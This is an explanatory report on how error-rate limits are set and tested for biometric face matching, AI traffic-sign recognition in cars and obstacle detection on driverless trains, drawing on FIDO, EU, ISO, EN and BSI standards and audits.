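The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for logging in without passwords, certifies two kinds of product. One unlocks a device or account with a face, finger, eye or voice. The other compares a selfie with the picture in an identity document, for instance when someone opens a bank account from home. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the limits for both:

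| Use | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| EES, face verification | 0.05% | below 1% |
| FIDO login, levels 1 and 2 | below 1% | below 7% |
| FIDO login, levels 1+ and 2+ | below 0.01% | below 5% |
| FIDO selfie check, level 1 | below 1% | below 7% |
| FIDO selfie check, level 2 | below 0.033% | below 7% (photo of the document) or 5% (picture from its chip) |

FIDO's main text and summary table give different false-accept limits for login levels 1+ and 2. The figures above come from the table, which the required sample sizes support.

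The EU rates in the table apply to a single attempt, while FIDO's apply to a transaction, which may include several attempts before the system accepts or rejects the user. An impostor who makes three independent attempts at a false match rate of 0.05 per cent has about a 0.15 per cent chance of being accepted, so the gap between the EES and the stricter FIDO login levels is wider than it looks.

A thief needs the phone itself to try to unlock it, and after a few failed attempts it typically requires a PIN. A false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000 equals the chance of guessing a four-digit PIN on the first try. At a border, officers can examine anyone the gate rejects, but if a million travellers include 100 impostors, a false non-match rate of 1 per cent sends nearly 10,000 honest travellers to the officers, about 100 for every impostor. Tightening the false match rate would send even more honest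 travellers to them.

The entry level for selfie checks tolerates a false-accept rate a hundred times higher than the stricter login levels, even though nobody watches a person taking a selfie at home. Risk does not explain this difference, which is partly due to the size of the test. A laboratory can form 300 pairs from 25 people, and if none of them falsely matches, the upper bound on the false-accept rate is 0.54 per cent at 80 per cent confidence. The vendor therefore has to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 with its own data. In Biometric Update's *Visions for future of digital identity verification converge around interoperability*, FIDO's certification director, Paul Heim, described the requirements as a balance that keeps the programme feasible for vendors.

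Vendors also use one sector's limits to argue against another's. In *BSI*, a comment on a German guideline for authentication devices, the industry association Eurosmart calls the false-accept limit at the guideline's highest level excessive. It cites 2015 guidelines from Frontex, the EU border agency, that accept a rate of 0.1 per cent for automated border gates.

Germany has a separate guideline for public authorities that covers the equipment and the process around the comparison. In the passport check described by BSI's *Technical Guideline TR-03121-3* (2018), the system reads the picture from the passport's chip, takes live pictures, checks their quality, looks for signs of an attack and then compares the live pictures with the one from the chip. A workflow separate from the border check must compare travellers with one another to measure performance and then delete the data. The guideline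 recommends that the police authority carry out the evaluation, separately from the capture system.

Version 6.0, valid since November 2023, has volumes on border control, immigration offices and identity documents, and BSI certifies components against a companion test specification. German law makes parts of it binding. Passport offices have had to take photographs live since May 2025, and the 18-month transition period for certified equipment ended at the start of November 2026.

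*Personal identification* (2026), a new specification from the European standards body CEN, sets out a common test method but deliberately leaves the limits to each use. An "application profile" for each use selects the tests and pass criteria. The specification also covers products that keep learning after approval, with repeated evaluations at set intervals.

### What the test has to look like

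ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for biometric performance testing, distinguishes three kinds of trial. A technology evaluation runs algorithms on stored pictures, as NIST does. In a scenario evaluation, recruited people use the complete system in a simulated setting. An operational evaluation measures real use. FIDO requires a scenario evaluation, while the monthly EES measurements are close to an operational one.

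FIDO requires at least 245 test subjects for the stricter login levels. Each of three adult age groups must make up 25 to 40 per cent of the subjects, with similar quotas for three ranges of skin tone, and men and women must each make up 40 to 60 per cent. Each subject completes ten transactions with changes in lighting, pose or expression. Laboratories may discard data only for reasons that are fixed beforehand and unrelated to the scores.

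FIDO's test crew is still easier to recognise correctly than the public. FIDO requires subjects who know the system and want to succeed, which is not true of every traveller. It also advises laboratories to leave out identical twins, who make up about 0.7 per cent of the US population, according to Grother.

If a test produces no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the true error rate. The 245 subjects form 29,890 pairs, so the bound is 3/29,890, or about 0.01 per cent. When errors do occur, biometric testers use the "rule of 30": after at least 30 errors, they can be 90 per cent confident that the true rate lies within 30 per cent of the observed one. A count of k independent errors has a relative standard deviation of about 1/√k, and a 90 per cent interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side, so the margin for 30 errors is 1.645/√30, or 0.30. Observing 30 errors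 takes about 60,000 comparisons at a false match rate of 0.05 per cent and about 3,000 at a false non-match rate of 1 per cent.

At threshold 0.70, the border gate had 50 false matches and 80 false non-matches, enough to estimate both rates. The margin of error for the false match rate is 1.645/√50, or 23 per cent of the measured rate, so the true rate probably lies between 0.038 and 0.062 per cent. The true false non-match rate probably lies between 0.65 and 0.95 per cent. The gate meets the limit on false non-matches, but its false match rate may exceed the limit. The operator could raise the threshold slightly, which would bring the false non-match rate closer to its limit, and test again on new data.

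These formulas assume independent comparisons, but each person appears in hundreds of pairs, and one person with a common type of face may cause many of the errors. FIDO's laboratories therefore use bootstrapping. They draw people at random from the test crew, allowing repeats, and recalculate the error rate. They do this at least 1,000 times to see how much the rate depends on who took part.

In FIDO's simulation, with 298,900 comparisons and errors scattered at random, a product could make 23 false accepts and still have an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on its false accept rate at 80 per cent confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, it could make only 17. At 80 per cent, a product whose true rate is exactly at the limit passes about one time in five. FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limit to avoid failing by chance.

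### Photographs and masks

Testers measure a false match rate using strangers who make no effort to look like anyone else. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask of the person they want to impersonate. Testers following ISO/IEC 30107-3 measure resistance to these attacks as the proportion that the system accepts. They calculate it separately for each "species" of attack, meaning attacks that use objects made by the same method.

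FIDO's laboratories choose 14 species of attack object, four of them tailored to the product's technology. They make one object of each species for each of 15 people and present it ten times, which gives 150 attacks per species and 2,100 in all. For selfie checks, no species may succeed in more than 7 per cent of its attacks (10 out of 150), and no more than 4 per cent of all attacks may succeed. For login products, the limit per species is 7 per cent at levels 2 and 2+ and 15 per cent at levels 1 and 1+.

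A product could meet a limit on the average rate and still be easy to fool with one method. Suppose a product stops every attack from 13 species but accepts a silicone mask in 75 of 150 attacks. Its overall rate is 3.6 per cent, within the 4 per cent limit, but an attacker with the mask succeeds half the time. Attackers choose their method, so the rate that matters is the one for the best method available to them.

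A 7 per cent limit on each transaction still gives an attacker who can retry a higher overall chance of success. FIDO lets selfie services allow up to five transactions. If each had an independent 7 per cent chance, the attacker would succeed at least once about 30 per cent of the time. The limit also applies to the observed rate, without a confidence bound. Ten successes in 150 attempts would meet it, but are compatible with a true rate of about 11 per cent.

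CEN's *Personal identification* (2018) applies ISO/IEC 30107 to automated border gates. It does not cover attacks at enrolment, so a gate can comply and still accept someone who got a manipulated photograph into a genuine passport.

### Injected video

An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a recording or a deepfake straight into the software, which is called an injection attack. A mask detector may miss this because there is no mask. In February 2026, Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium said that detection of presentation attacks, such as masks, was fairly mature and that the industry's main fear was injection, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*.

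FIDO sets no limit for injection attacks. The vendor documents its defences, such as flashing colours on the user's face in a random order, and the laboratory checks the documentation. Under the European specification CEN/TS 18099, laboratories also attack the product. According to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, the draft had three levels of attack and covered voices and irises as well as faces. Defences can also reject genuine users, and iProov (2026), a vendor certified under the specification, puts the maximum share a product may reject at 15 per cent.

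An international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft in June 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Unissey levels up biometric injection attack detection certification*. Its drafters have to reconcile two ways of testing. Biometric testers estimate error rates from large samples, while security testers ask "did I get in or not?", as one participant put it in Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. The second approach suits injection attacks better because an attacker who manages to replace the camera's video once can usually do it again.

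### Error rates for different groups

NIST noted in its 2017 evaluation that false match rates vary with ethnicity, age and sex. Its larger 2019 study of demographic effects found that, in one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. The differences depended heavily on the algorithm, so a buyer needs results for the specific product.

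The EES limits apply only to the average, which can hide poor performance for one group, as in Wiesbrock's railway example. If the false match rate were 0.02 per cent for four-fifths of travellers and 0.17 per cent for the rest, the average would be exactly 0.05 per cent and the system would still comply. A stranger using a stolen passport would be more likely to pass if its owner belonged to the smaller group.

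The monthly measurement can hide the problem further. Randomly chosen records mostly belong to people who differ in age, sex or origin from the person being checked, so the software easily tells them apart. A real impostor will look for a passport whose owner looks similar.

In FIDO's optional test by demographic group, the false-reject rate must be below 6 per cent for each of three age groups, two genders and three ranges of skin tone. FIDO set this limit above the 5 per cent for the whole test crew so that groups, which may have only about 50 members each, would rarely fail by chance alone. The test does not cover false accepts, where NIST found the largest differences between groups.

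Extending the EES error limits to demographic groups would not require a new test crew, because the system already records each traveller's sex, nationality and date of birth. eu-LISA could calculate separate error rates for each group from the comparisons it makes every month, and could compare travellers with others of the same sex, age and region.

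## Traffic-sign recognition: adapting car safety and security standards to a neural network

EU law specifies error rates for face matching at the border, but the main car safety standards specify none for a neural network that reads traffic signs. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) describes a joint audit of such a network by the car-parts maker ZF, the testing company TÜViT and BSI. They could derive their requirements from existing standards, but they had to choose the numerical limits themselves.

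A sign-recognition system that only shows the speed limit on the dashboard can do little harm, because the driver still chooses the speed. The risk grows once the car adjusts its own speed to the signs. ISO 26262 then covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate for the conditions, and ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 cover attacks.

### Grading a hazard under ISO 26262

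Engineers who apply ISO 26262 begin with a hazard in a particular driving situation and rate it on three scales. For example, the network might misread a 30 km/h sign as 80, causing the car's automatic speed control to accelerate towards people crossing the road.

Severity runs from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for injuries likely to kill. A car travelling at well over 50 km/h can easily kill a pedestrian, so the rating is S3. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and measures how often the car is in the situation, regardless of how often the network makes the mistake. If such streets account for 1 to 10 per cent of driving time, the rating is E3. Controllability is C1 if at least 99 per cent of drivers would avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90 per cent would, and C3 if fewer would. An attentive driver who feels the car surge forward can brake, so C1 is defensible.

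A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Adding the digits gives the same result: 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management. The example adds up to 7, so it is ASIL A, the grade that Alagarswamy and colleagues assumed for a sign reader whose output feeds an automated speed control. The grade can rise even if the network and its mistake stay the same. If the driver may watch a film instead of the road, controllability changes to C3 and the grade rises to ASIL C. For a delivery van with the same automation that spends a fifth of its time on such streets, exposure is E4 and the grade is ASIL D.

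The ASIL determines which development and test methods ISO 26262 recommends. The standard marks highly recommended methods with "++" and recommended methods with "+". An "o" means the standard makes no recommendation for or against a method, although Alagarswamy and colleagues describe it as "not recommended". Branch coverage, for example, measures whether the tests have taken every path out of each decision in the code. The standard recommends it at ASIL A and highly recommends it from ASIL B upwards.

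Branch coverage works well for hand-written code, where a dangerous error may be in a branch that no test has reached. But a neural network runs nearly the same multiplications for every picture, so a single photograph of a stop sign can exercise almost all the code. The tester still knows very little about how the network will classify the next sign.

### Harm without a fault under ISO 21448

A network can misread a sign in heavy rain even when it is working as its engineers built it. ISO 21448 covers harm that arises this way, without a malfunction. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the displayed speed limit without looking at the road.

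The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The developers of a sign reader probably know that a low sun can wash out the camera image, but they may not know that the network mistakes the speed sticker on the back of a lorry for the road's speed limit. Test drives and randomly varied simulations can reveal such a scenario. The developers can then make it safe by improving the function or switching it off in the conditions where it fails.

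Nobody can list the scenarios that remain unknown, so under ISO 21448 the developers set an acceptance criterion, such as a tolerable rate of harmful events. From it they derive a validation target, such as a distance to drive without a dangerous misreading. The standard does not specify values for either, so the developers must supply them.

### Rating an attack under ISO/SAE 21434

BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* illustrates two attacks on sign recognition. In an adversarial attack, someone makes small changes to the image of a stop sign, and the network reads it as a 100 km/h limit. In a poisoning attack, someone doctors some training pictures so that each contains a trigger, such as a yellow sticky note. The trained network misreads signs that carry the trigger but reads all others correctly, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the manipulation.

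ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how to analyse such threats. Engineers identify what an attacker could damage, in this case the correct reading of a speed limit, and rate the consequences from negligible to severe. They then trace the steps an attack would require and rate its feasibility from very low to high, for example by considering the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment needed. The two ratings together give a risk value, and the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

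Poisoning the sign reader is hard if the manufacturer records and labels all its own pictures, but easier if it buys data or a pre-trained network. Projecting a false speed limit onto a wall requires only a projector and a suitable spot. BSI points out that cameras pick up projected signs just as they do metal ones, so the system needs contextual information to reject them. A more accurate classifier would not help, because it would read the false sign correctly.

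Attacks that succeed in a laboratory may also fail on the road. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests on commercial systems, whereas earlier researchers had generally attacked academic models. The attacks did not work reliably across vehicle models or types of sign, so an engineer has to rate feasibility for the particular car. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes grading the evidence for a threat on four levels, from theoretical research unconnected with driving to a weakness that someone has exploited in practice. Either rating can change quickly if someone publishes a pattern that works on a popular car, because other attackers then only need to print it.

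ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cyber security a condition of type approval. The manufacturer must have a certified security management system and show that it has dealt with the risks to each type of vehicle. *Automotive Cyber Security*, a position paper from the German car industry association (VDA), says ISO/SAE 21434 helps companies set up the management system. Audi (2025) describes periodic audits by technical services on the authorities' behalf and recertification every three years.

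None of these standards was written for neural networks. In a June 2023 talk, BSI (2023) described the important car regulations as largely lacking AI-specific features.

### Deriving 50 requirements

In eeNews Europe's *RD project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars*, BSI's Silke Bargstädt-Franke explained the choice of industrial partners: "testing standards cannot be developed on paper". The partners extracted the parts of existing standards that were relevant to AI and reworded them for neural networks. The resulting 50 requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation over the system's whole life, but not fairness or privacy.

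The rewording ranged from slight to drastic. ISO 26262 recommends testing a system against worst-case errors, which became Requirement 7, that performance must comply with the allowed worst-case error. The standard also recommends comparing the finished system with the model from which engineers designed it. A neural network has no such model for its individual decisions, so under Requirement 33 those decisions must be explained in a way that engineers can compare with what they intended. Under Requirement 30, the datasets for training, testing and evaluation must be independent of one another.

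The partners sorted the requirements by whether they apply to the entire system or only to its AI part, and graded each for ASIL A to D with the plus signs of ISO 26262. They also rated how hard it would be to transfer a requirement to another driving function and to test it there:

| Requirement | Applicability | Work to make it concrete | Testability | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7: worst-case error | complex | major | high | measurement |
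| 30: independent datasets | simple | minor | high | inspection of evidence |
| 33: explained decisions | complex | minor | medium | both |

All three are highly recommended at every ASIL, so the grade doesn't affect whether an auditor applies them. Requirement 7 also has no numerical limit that becomes stricter from A to D. It is rated highly testable because accuracy is easy to measure once someone has decided which worst case to test and how many errors to allow. The "major" work in the table includes making those decisions.

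To choose a driving function for testing the requirements, the partners compared ten by safety relevance, complexity, ease of attack, resources needed and how far the results would apply elsewhere. They rejected route planning because it did not directly affect safety, and collision avoidance because it would take too many resources. Lane keeping, road-user detection and the traffic-sign assistant remained. They chose the sign assistant because it was the simplest, although its safety relevance was low. Auditing road-user detection would have been a harder test of the method.

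### Three requirements tried on one network

The test network was a ResNet-18, a common design for image recognition. The partners trained it on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection with 43 classes of signs. The network only classified signs that another program would already have found and cut out of the camera image, so the audit did not cover signs which that program might miss. For each requirement, the auditors chose and justified any parameters, described the procedure and gave a verdict.

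| Requirement | Test | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | accuracy in simulated heavy rain | above 90% | about 79%: fail |
| 7, second version | accuracy under a digital attack | above 90% | about 21%: fail |
| 30 | inspection of the data, its documentation and the code | independent datasets | pass |
| 33 | heat maps for 60 pictures from each class | decision depends on the sign's figure, colour or shape | pass |

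Alagarswamy and colleagues present the 90 per cent limit as an example. They reason that heavy rain is common in Germany and that a driver's aid would still be reliable enough at this accuracy. They leave it to experts in the field to justify the limit for a real product.

The rain test used 2,580 pictures. By the usual approximation, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points, so chance does not explain the failure. A result closer to the limit would have been harder to judge, and the auditors set no confidence level. A network would need to score about 91 per cent on a sample of this size to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its accuracy is above 90 per cent.

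Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, although a car that reads a 30 limit as 80 may hit a pedestrian, while one that reads 80 as 30 slows down unnecessarily. A network could reach 91 per cent accuracy even if most of its errors were speed limits read too high. The 2,580 pictures equal 60 for each of the 43 classes, which suggests that rare signs counted as much as common ones. An auditor concerned about speed control would need a separate cap on readings that are too high.

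The partners had trained the network without augmentation, the common practice of adding altered pictures, such as blurred or artificially rainy ones, to the training data. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the sign readers in production cars, but it does show that the test can reject a network. Whether the test rejects the right networks depends partly on how realistic the simulated rain is, and Alagarswamy and colleagues want experts to check the strength and structure of the drops.

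The attack used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error while keeping the total change within a limit. The limit was 0.3, but the paper does not give the scale or the number of steps, which another laboratory would need to repeat the test. The attack altered the image file directly, whereas Alagarswamy and colleagues consider attacks on the physical sign a greater threat and more important to test. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), an earlier case study on traffic signs, warns that attacks differ greatly in the effort they require and that not all are realistic.

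The same network had a measured accuracy of 79 per cent in one version of Requirement 7 and 21 per cent in the other, with the same limit in both. Neither version necessarily tests the worst case, since fog, snow or a dirty lens might be harder than rain. If manufacturers may decide what counts as the worst case, they can choose mild conditions, so the auditor has to examine that choice as closely as the score.

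For Requirement 30, the auditors found that the developers had split the data into three sets before training. They considered the sets independent and passed the network. But Alagarswamy and colleagues say that pictures from one video scene must not appear in different sets, so separate files are not enough. This benchmark's training pictures come in series that show the same sign as the car approaches, and the paper does not record whether the split kept each series together.

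For Requirement 33, the auditors used Grad-CAM, a method that colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's decision. The centre of the picture mattered most in all 43 classes, so the network passed. This is weak evidence because the pictures were already cropped around the signs. A Grad-CAM map centred on the sign does not show whether the network used the first digit of "30" or only the red ring, which other speed limits share. The paper mentions that it may be possible to measure automatically how much the background contributes to a decision. Auditors could at least set a numerical limit for that measurement, although it would not show whether the network relied only on the red ring.

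### What has followed since the audit

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. According to its introduction, it does not list detailed requirements because AI has too many uses in cars and the technology changes too quickly. Instead, each project has to build its own assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI parts of the vehicle.

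Engineers still analyse hazards for the whole vehicle, so they would assign an ASIL to the 30 km/h street example as before. They then derive requirements for the network. The specification has sections on designing metrics and thresholds and on combining numerical targets with other arguments. It also covers specifying, verifying and maintaining the dataset, so a check like Requirement 30 has an established place in the development process. ISO says the specification is already due for revision.

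A companion specification, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (April 2025), covers cars that drive themselves under certain conditions, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these cars. The specification does not cover a dashboard sign display, but it would cover the same network inside an automated driving system. Systems in operation or under development before publication are exempt. ISO marked this document for revision too, in December 2025.

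BSI described its project with ZF and TÜViT as a first step towards a technical guideline. B2B Cyber Security reported that a follow-up project was meant to develop concrete test criteria. In January 2025, BSI submitted its *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to the UN working party on automated vehicles. The 2023 audit had relied on expert judgement both to choose the 90 per cent figure when deriving requirements and to confirm that the rain was realistic when evaluating them.

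The UN has moved more slowly. According to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*, the group working on AI in vehicles was still defining terms and collecting use cases in January 2026, and Canada's representative cautioned against treating regulation as mature. In Germany, 24 partners are developing a uniform way to prove the safety of AI for vehicle approval. Their project, described in Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, has a budget of €34.5 million and runs until February 2028.

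### An ASIL without an error rate

An ASIL specifies how rigorously engineers must work, but not how often a network may misread a sign. This is a serious objection to using ASILs for machine learning. Rigorous work removes mistakes from hand-written code, and engineers can aim for none, but a trained network will always make some. An auditor therefore needs to know how many are acceptable.

The failure rates in ISO 26262 apply only to random hardware failures. At ASIL D, the usual target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. If a car passes ten speed signs an hour, applying this target to the network would allow fewer than one dangerous misreading per billion signs. As in aviation, that limit is too strict to confirm by physical testing.

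One reply is that the limit belongs to the car as a whole. Suppose that the people responsible will tolerate one uncorrected surge in speed per million hours of driving. Suppose also that a comparison with a digital map catches 99 of every 100 dangerous misreadings and that the driver corrects 99 of every 100 that remain. The network may then make p dangerous misreadings per sign, where

10 × p × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

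and p is 0.001. The limit depends heavily on the other safeguards:

| Safeguards besides the network | Dangerous misreadings allowed | Error-free signs needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| map and driver | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| driver only | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| neither | 1 in 10 million | about 30 million |

Engineers can therefore derive a testable error rate, even though the ASIL does not contain one. The calculation also shows why a 90 per cent limit chosen for a dashboard display may be far too lax for speed control.

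This reply relies on redundancy, and the two factors of 0.01 can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. A map is most likely to be out of date at new roadworks, where signs may also be temporary, crooked or dirty. If the map catches only 90 per cent of the misreadings there, the network's limit tightens to 1 in 10,000. ISO 26262 lets engineers meet an ASIL D requirement with two elements developed to ASIL B, provided the two are sufficiently independent. Two networks trained on the same pictures probably would not be, because the same downpour could mislead both.

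Monitoring can cover some of the remaining cases. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that detect when the data a car encounters differs from its training data. In a sudden downpour, the car could then warn the driver and stop adjusting its speed to the signs. But the monitor will miss some unfamiliar scenes and raise false alarms about ordinary ones, so it needs its own limits on both kinds of error. It may also miss an attack designed to look like an ordinary picture.

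These replies show that engineers can derive an error rate, but the result can vary between manufacturers. Two manufacturers with the same network and the same ASIL may assume different catch rates for their maps and end up with limits that differ by a factor of a hundred. An auditor can ask for the measurements behind each factor, but ISO 26262 provides no common value to compare the final figure with.

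Retraining the network also means testing it against the derived figure again. UN guidance adopted in June 2024, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that AI software updates not significantly change a certified function unless the certification is renewed.

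## Obstacle detection for driverless trains: from a tolerable hazard rate to a detection rate

The integrity levels in railway standards come with numerical failure rates, whereas an ASIL gives carmakers no error rate for a neural network. Engineers who know how often a train meets an obstacle can use these rates to work out how many obstacles its detector may miss. Driverless metros have mostly not needed this calculation, because walls and platform doors keep people off their tracks. A regional train passes level crossings, footpaths and trees, so its driver has to watch the line.

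From January 2022 to March 2025, a German consortium led by Siemens studied how machine learning could safely take over this task in a project called safe.trAIn. Its members included train makers, research institutes, standards bodies and three TÜV testing companies. The partners built a prototype detector and wrote an example safety case, which the testing companies then assessed.

### How a hazard gets an integrity level

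IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety functions, and many industries have adapted it. On European railways, EN 50126 sets out the safety process from the first hazard analysis to operation, EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and their safety cases, and EN 50716 covers software.

The process starts from a hazard, such as a train that does not react to an obstacle on its track. The people responsible for the railway estimate the consequences and decide how often per operating hour they can accept the hazard, which is the tolerable hazard rate. EU Regulation 402/2013 allows three ways of justifying a risk: following codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. For explicit estimates, a 2015 amendment added targets for technical failures. The target is 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for a failure that could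 lead directly to an accident with many victims, and 10⁻⁷ if the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one.

Engineers then share the tolerable rate among the functions that could cause the hazard. Suppose that the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour and that a failure of the detector, the control computer or the brakes would be enough. The three rates must add up to no more than 10⁻⁷, so the engineers might allow the detector 8 × 10⁻⁸ and the other two 10⁻⁸ each. Each share corresponds to a safety integrity level (SIL):

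| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper one, so all three functions in the example are SIL 3. The rail standards use only the hourly rates. The right-hand column comes from IEC 61508 and applies to functions needed at most once a year.

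A SIL also sets how rigorously engineers must work, as an ASIL does. Engineers calculate rates for random faults, such as a broken relay, and use prescribed methods to counter design mistakes. A neural network's misses fit neither category well, because they are systematic but engineers can measure them only statistically.

### One missed obstacle in 10,000

Suppose that a train meets an obstacle once per 1,000 hours and that the railway tolerates at most one missed obstacle per 10 million hours. The train would meet 10,000 obstacles in that time, so the detector may miss at most 1 in 10,000. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes 29,956 independent encounters without a miss, by the zero-failure formula. A thousand trains running day and night would need almost three and a half years to meet that many obstacles.

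As with the baler, the limit depends on an estimate of how often the danger arises. If the train instead meets an obstacle every 100 hours, the detector may miss only 1 in 100,000. The calculation also assumes that detector failures can take up the entire tolerable hazard rate. If failures of the brakes and the control computer take up half of it, the detector's limit falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, and the number of encounters needed to test it doubles.

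### Several detectors, many pictures

Redundancy seems to reduce the testing needed. If two detectors each miss 1 obstacle in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in 10,000. Testers could check each detector with 299 encounters.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies this idea to freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. It sets a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which it classes as SIL 3, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. The basic module pairs a neural network with conventional image processing and reports an obstacle if either one finds it. With a miss rate of 4 per cent for each, both fail in 0.16 per cent of cases. The paper assumes that the module must handle an obstacle or a degraded picture twice a day. A single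 module would then fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, over a thousand times the tolerable rate. With three modules, and a rule that the train brakes whenever they disagree, the calculated rate falls to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This calculation multiplies six miss rates of 4 per cent as if they were independent. Suppose instead that one obstacle in 1,000 is almost invisible to every camera, such as a person in dark clothes at the mouth of a tunnel. All six channels would miss it, and the hazard rate would be at least 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 800 times the limit. To stay within the limit, no more than about one obstacle in 830,000 can be missed by all six channels. The engineers have avoided a hard test of the detector, but testing independence is also hard, because confirming that proportion directly would take some 2.5 million encounters.

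Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing independence by comparing the pixels on which each channel based its decision. If the two sets of pixels are statistically unrelated, they treat the misses as independent. This is weak evidence, because two channels can examine different parts of a dark picture and both miss an obstacle. Fog and snow can also affect every camera at once. The paper relies on at least one channel recognising such conditions and stopping the train.

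As Gleirscher and colleagues point out, EN 50129 also poses a formal obstacle because it accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, not against the errors of a trained network. They therefore turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products.

A mix of sensor types should share fewer weaknesses than six cameras do. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, works in the dark, but thick fog can impair both lidar and cameras. Every additional channel that can stop the train also adds false alarms. If each of six channels raised one false alarm per 100 hours, at different times, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

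A camera that takes ten pictures a second records 100 pictures of the same person in ten seconds, but these are close to a single trial, like the repeated pictures of one worker at the baler. The person looks larger as the train approaches, but the clearest pictures come too late. A train that brakes at 1 m/s² from 125 km/h needs about 600 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. If the detector first detects the person at 300 metres, the train can slow down but cannot avoid the collision.

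### Machine learning under EN 50716 and TR 5469

EN 50716 grades software techniques for each SIL and marks AI and machine learning "not recommended" from SIL 1 to SIL 4. According to TÜV Rheinland's final project report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), a company that wants to use them anyway must justify the choice for the specific application, and it will also fail to meet many of the standard's other requirements for activities and documents. EN 50126 and EN 50129 still apply to the train as a whole.

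Röhrig suggests borrowing measures from several other documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 for cars and ISO/IEC TR 5469. There is no accepted set of measures for any SIL, so the company has to show that the measures it borrows are effective enough for the SIL in question.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, classifies AI by its role and by how well engineers can check it. The role determines the usage level:

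- **A:** the AI is part of the safety-related system in operation. Level A1 applies if it can make the function's decisions automatically, and A2 if it cannot, for example because it only runs diagnostics.
- **B:** engineers use the AI only to develop the safety-related system, with the same division into B1 and B2.
- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by making it act more often.
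- **D:** the AI is outside the safety function, and separation prevents it from having any effect.

The technology class depends on the available methods. In class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the additional methods needed. In class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

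A detector that stops the train by itself is at level A1. A short decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might fall into class I. A deep neural network belongs to class II at best, and only if methods that work can be found. An auditor can therefore use the classification to locate the difficulty, but not to resolve it.

A technical report contains no requirements, so ISO and IEC began work on a successor, the TS 22440 series, with requirements in part 1, guidance in part 2 and examples in part 3. An auditor could assess a product against part 1, although a technical specification ranks below a full international standard. All three parts were still drafts in 2025, so anyone citing them in a contract should first check the current stage of each.

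### How safe.trAIn built its case

The partners first examined more than 80 standards, drafts and other documents. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, reports that the partners found too little experience with most of these documents to recommend how to apply them at a particular SIL. They took the structure of the safety case from EN 50129 and added material on machine learning.

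Their analysis showed that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so they set the limit as a probability of failure on demand instead of an hourly rate. Event trees, which trace the possible outcomes of each encounter, gave a limit of 1 per cent. The detector therefore needs a recall of 99 per cent, meaning that it must find 99 of every 100 real obstacles.

Meller and colleagues equate this limit with SIL 2. Strictly, SIL 2 begins just below 1 per cent, and it also sets requirements for development that a detector does not meet just by reaching the figure. The choice still makes testing far easier, because 299 independent encounters without a miss would be enough, as for the baler.

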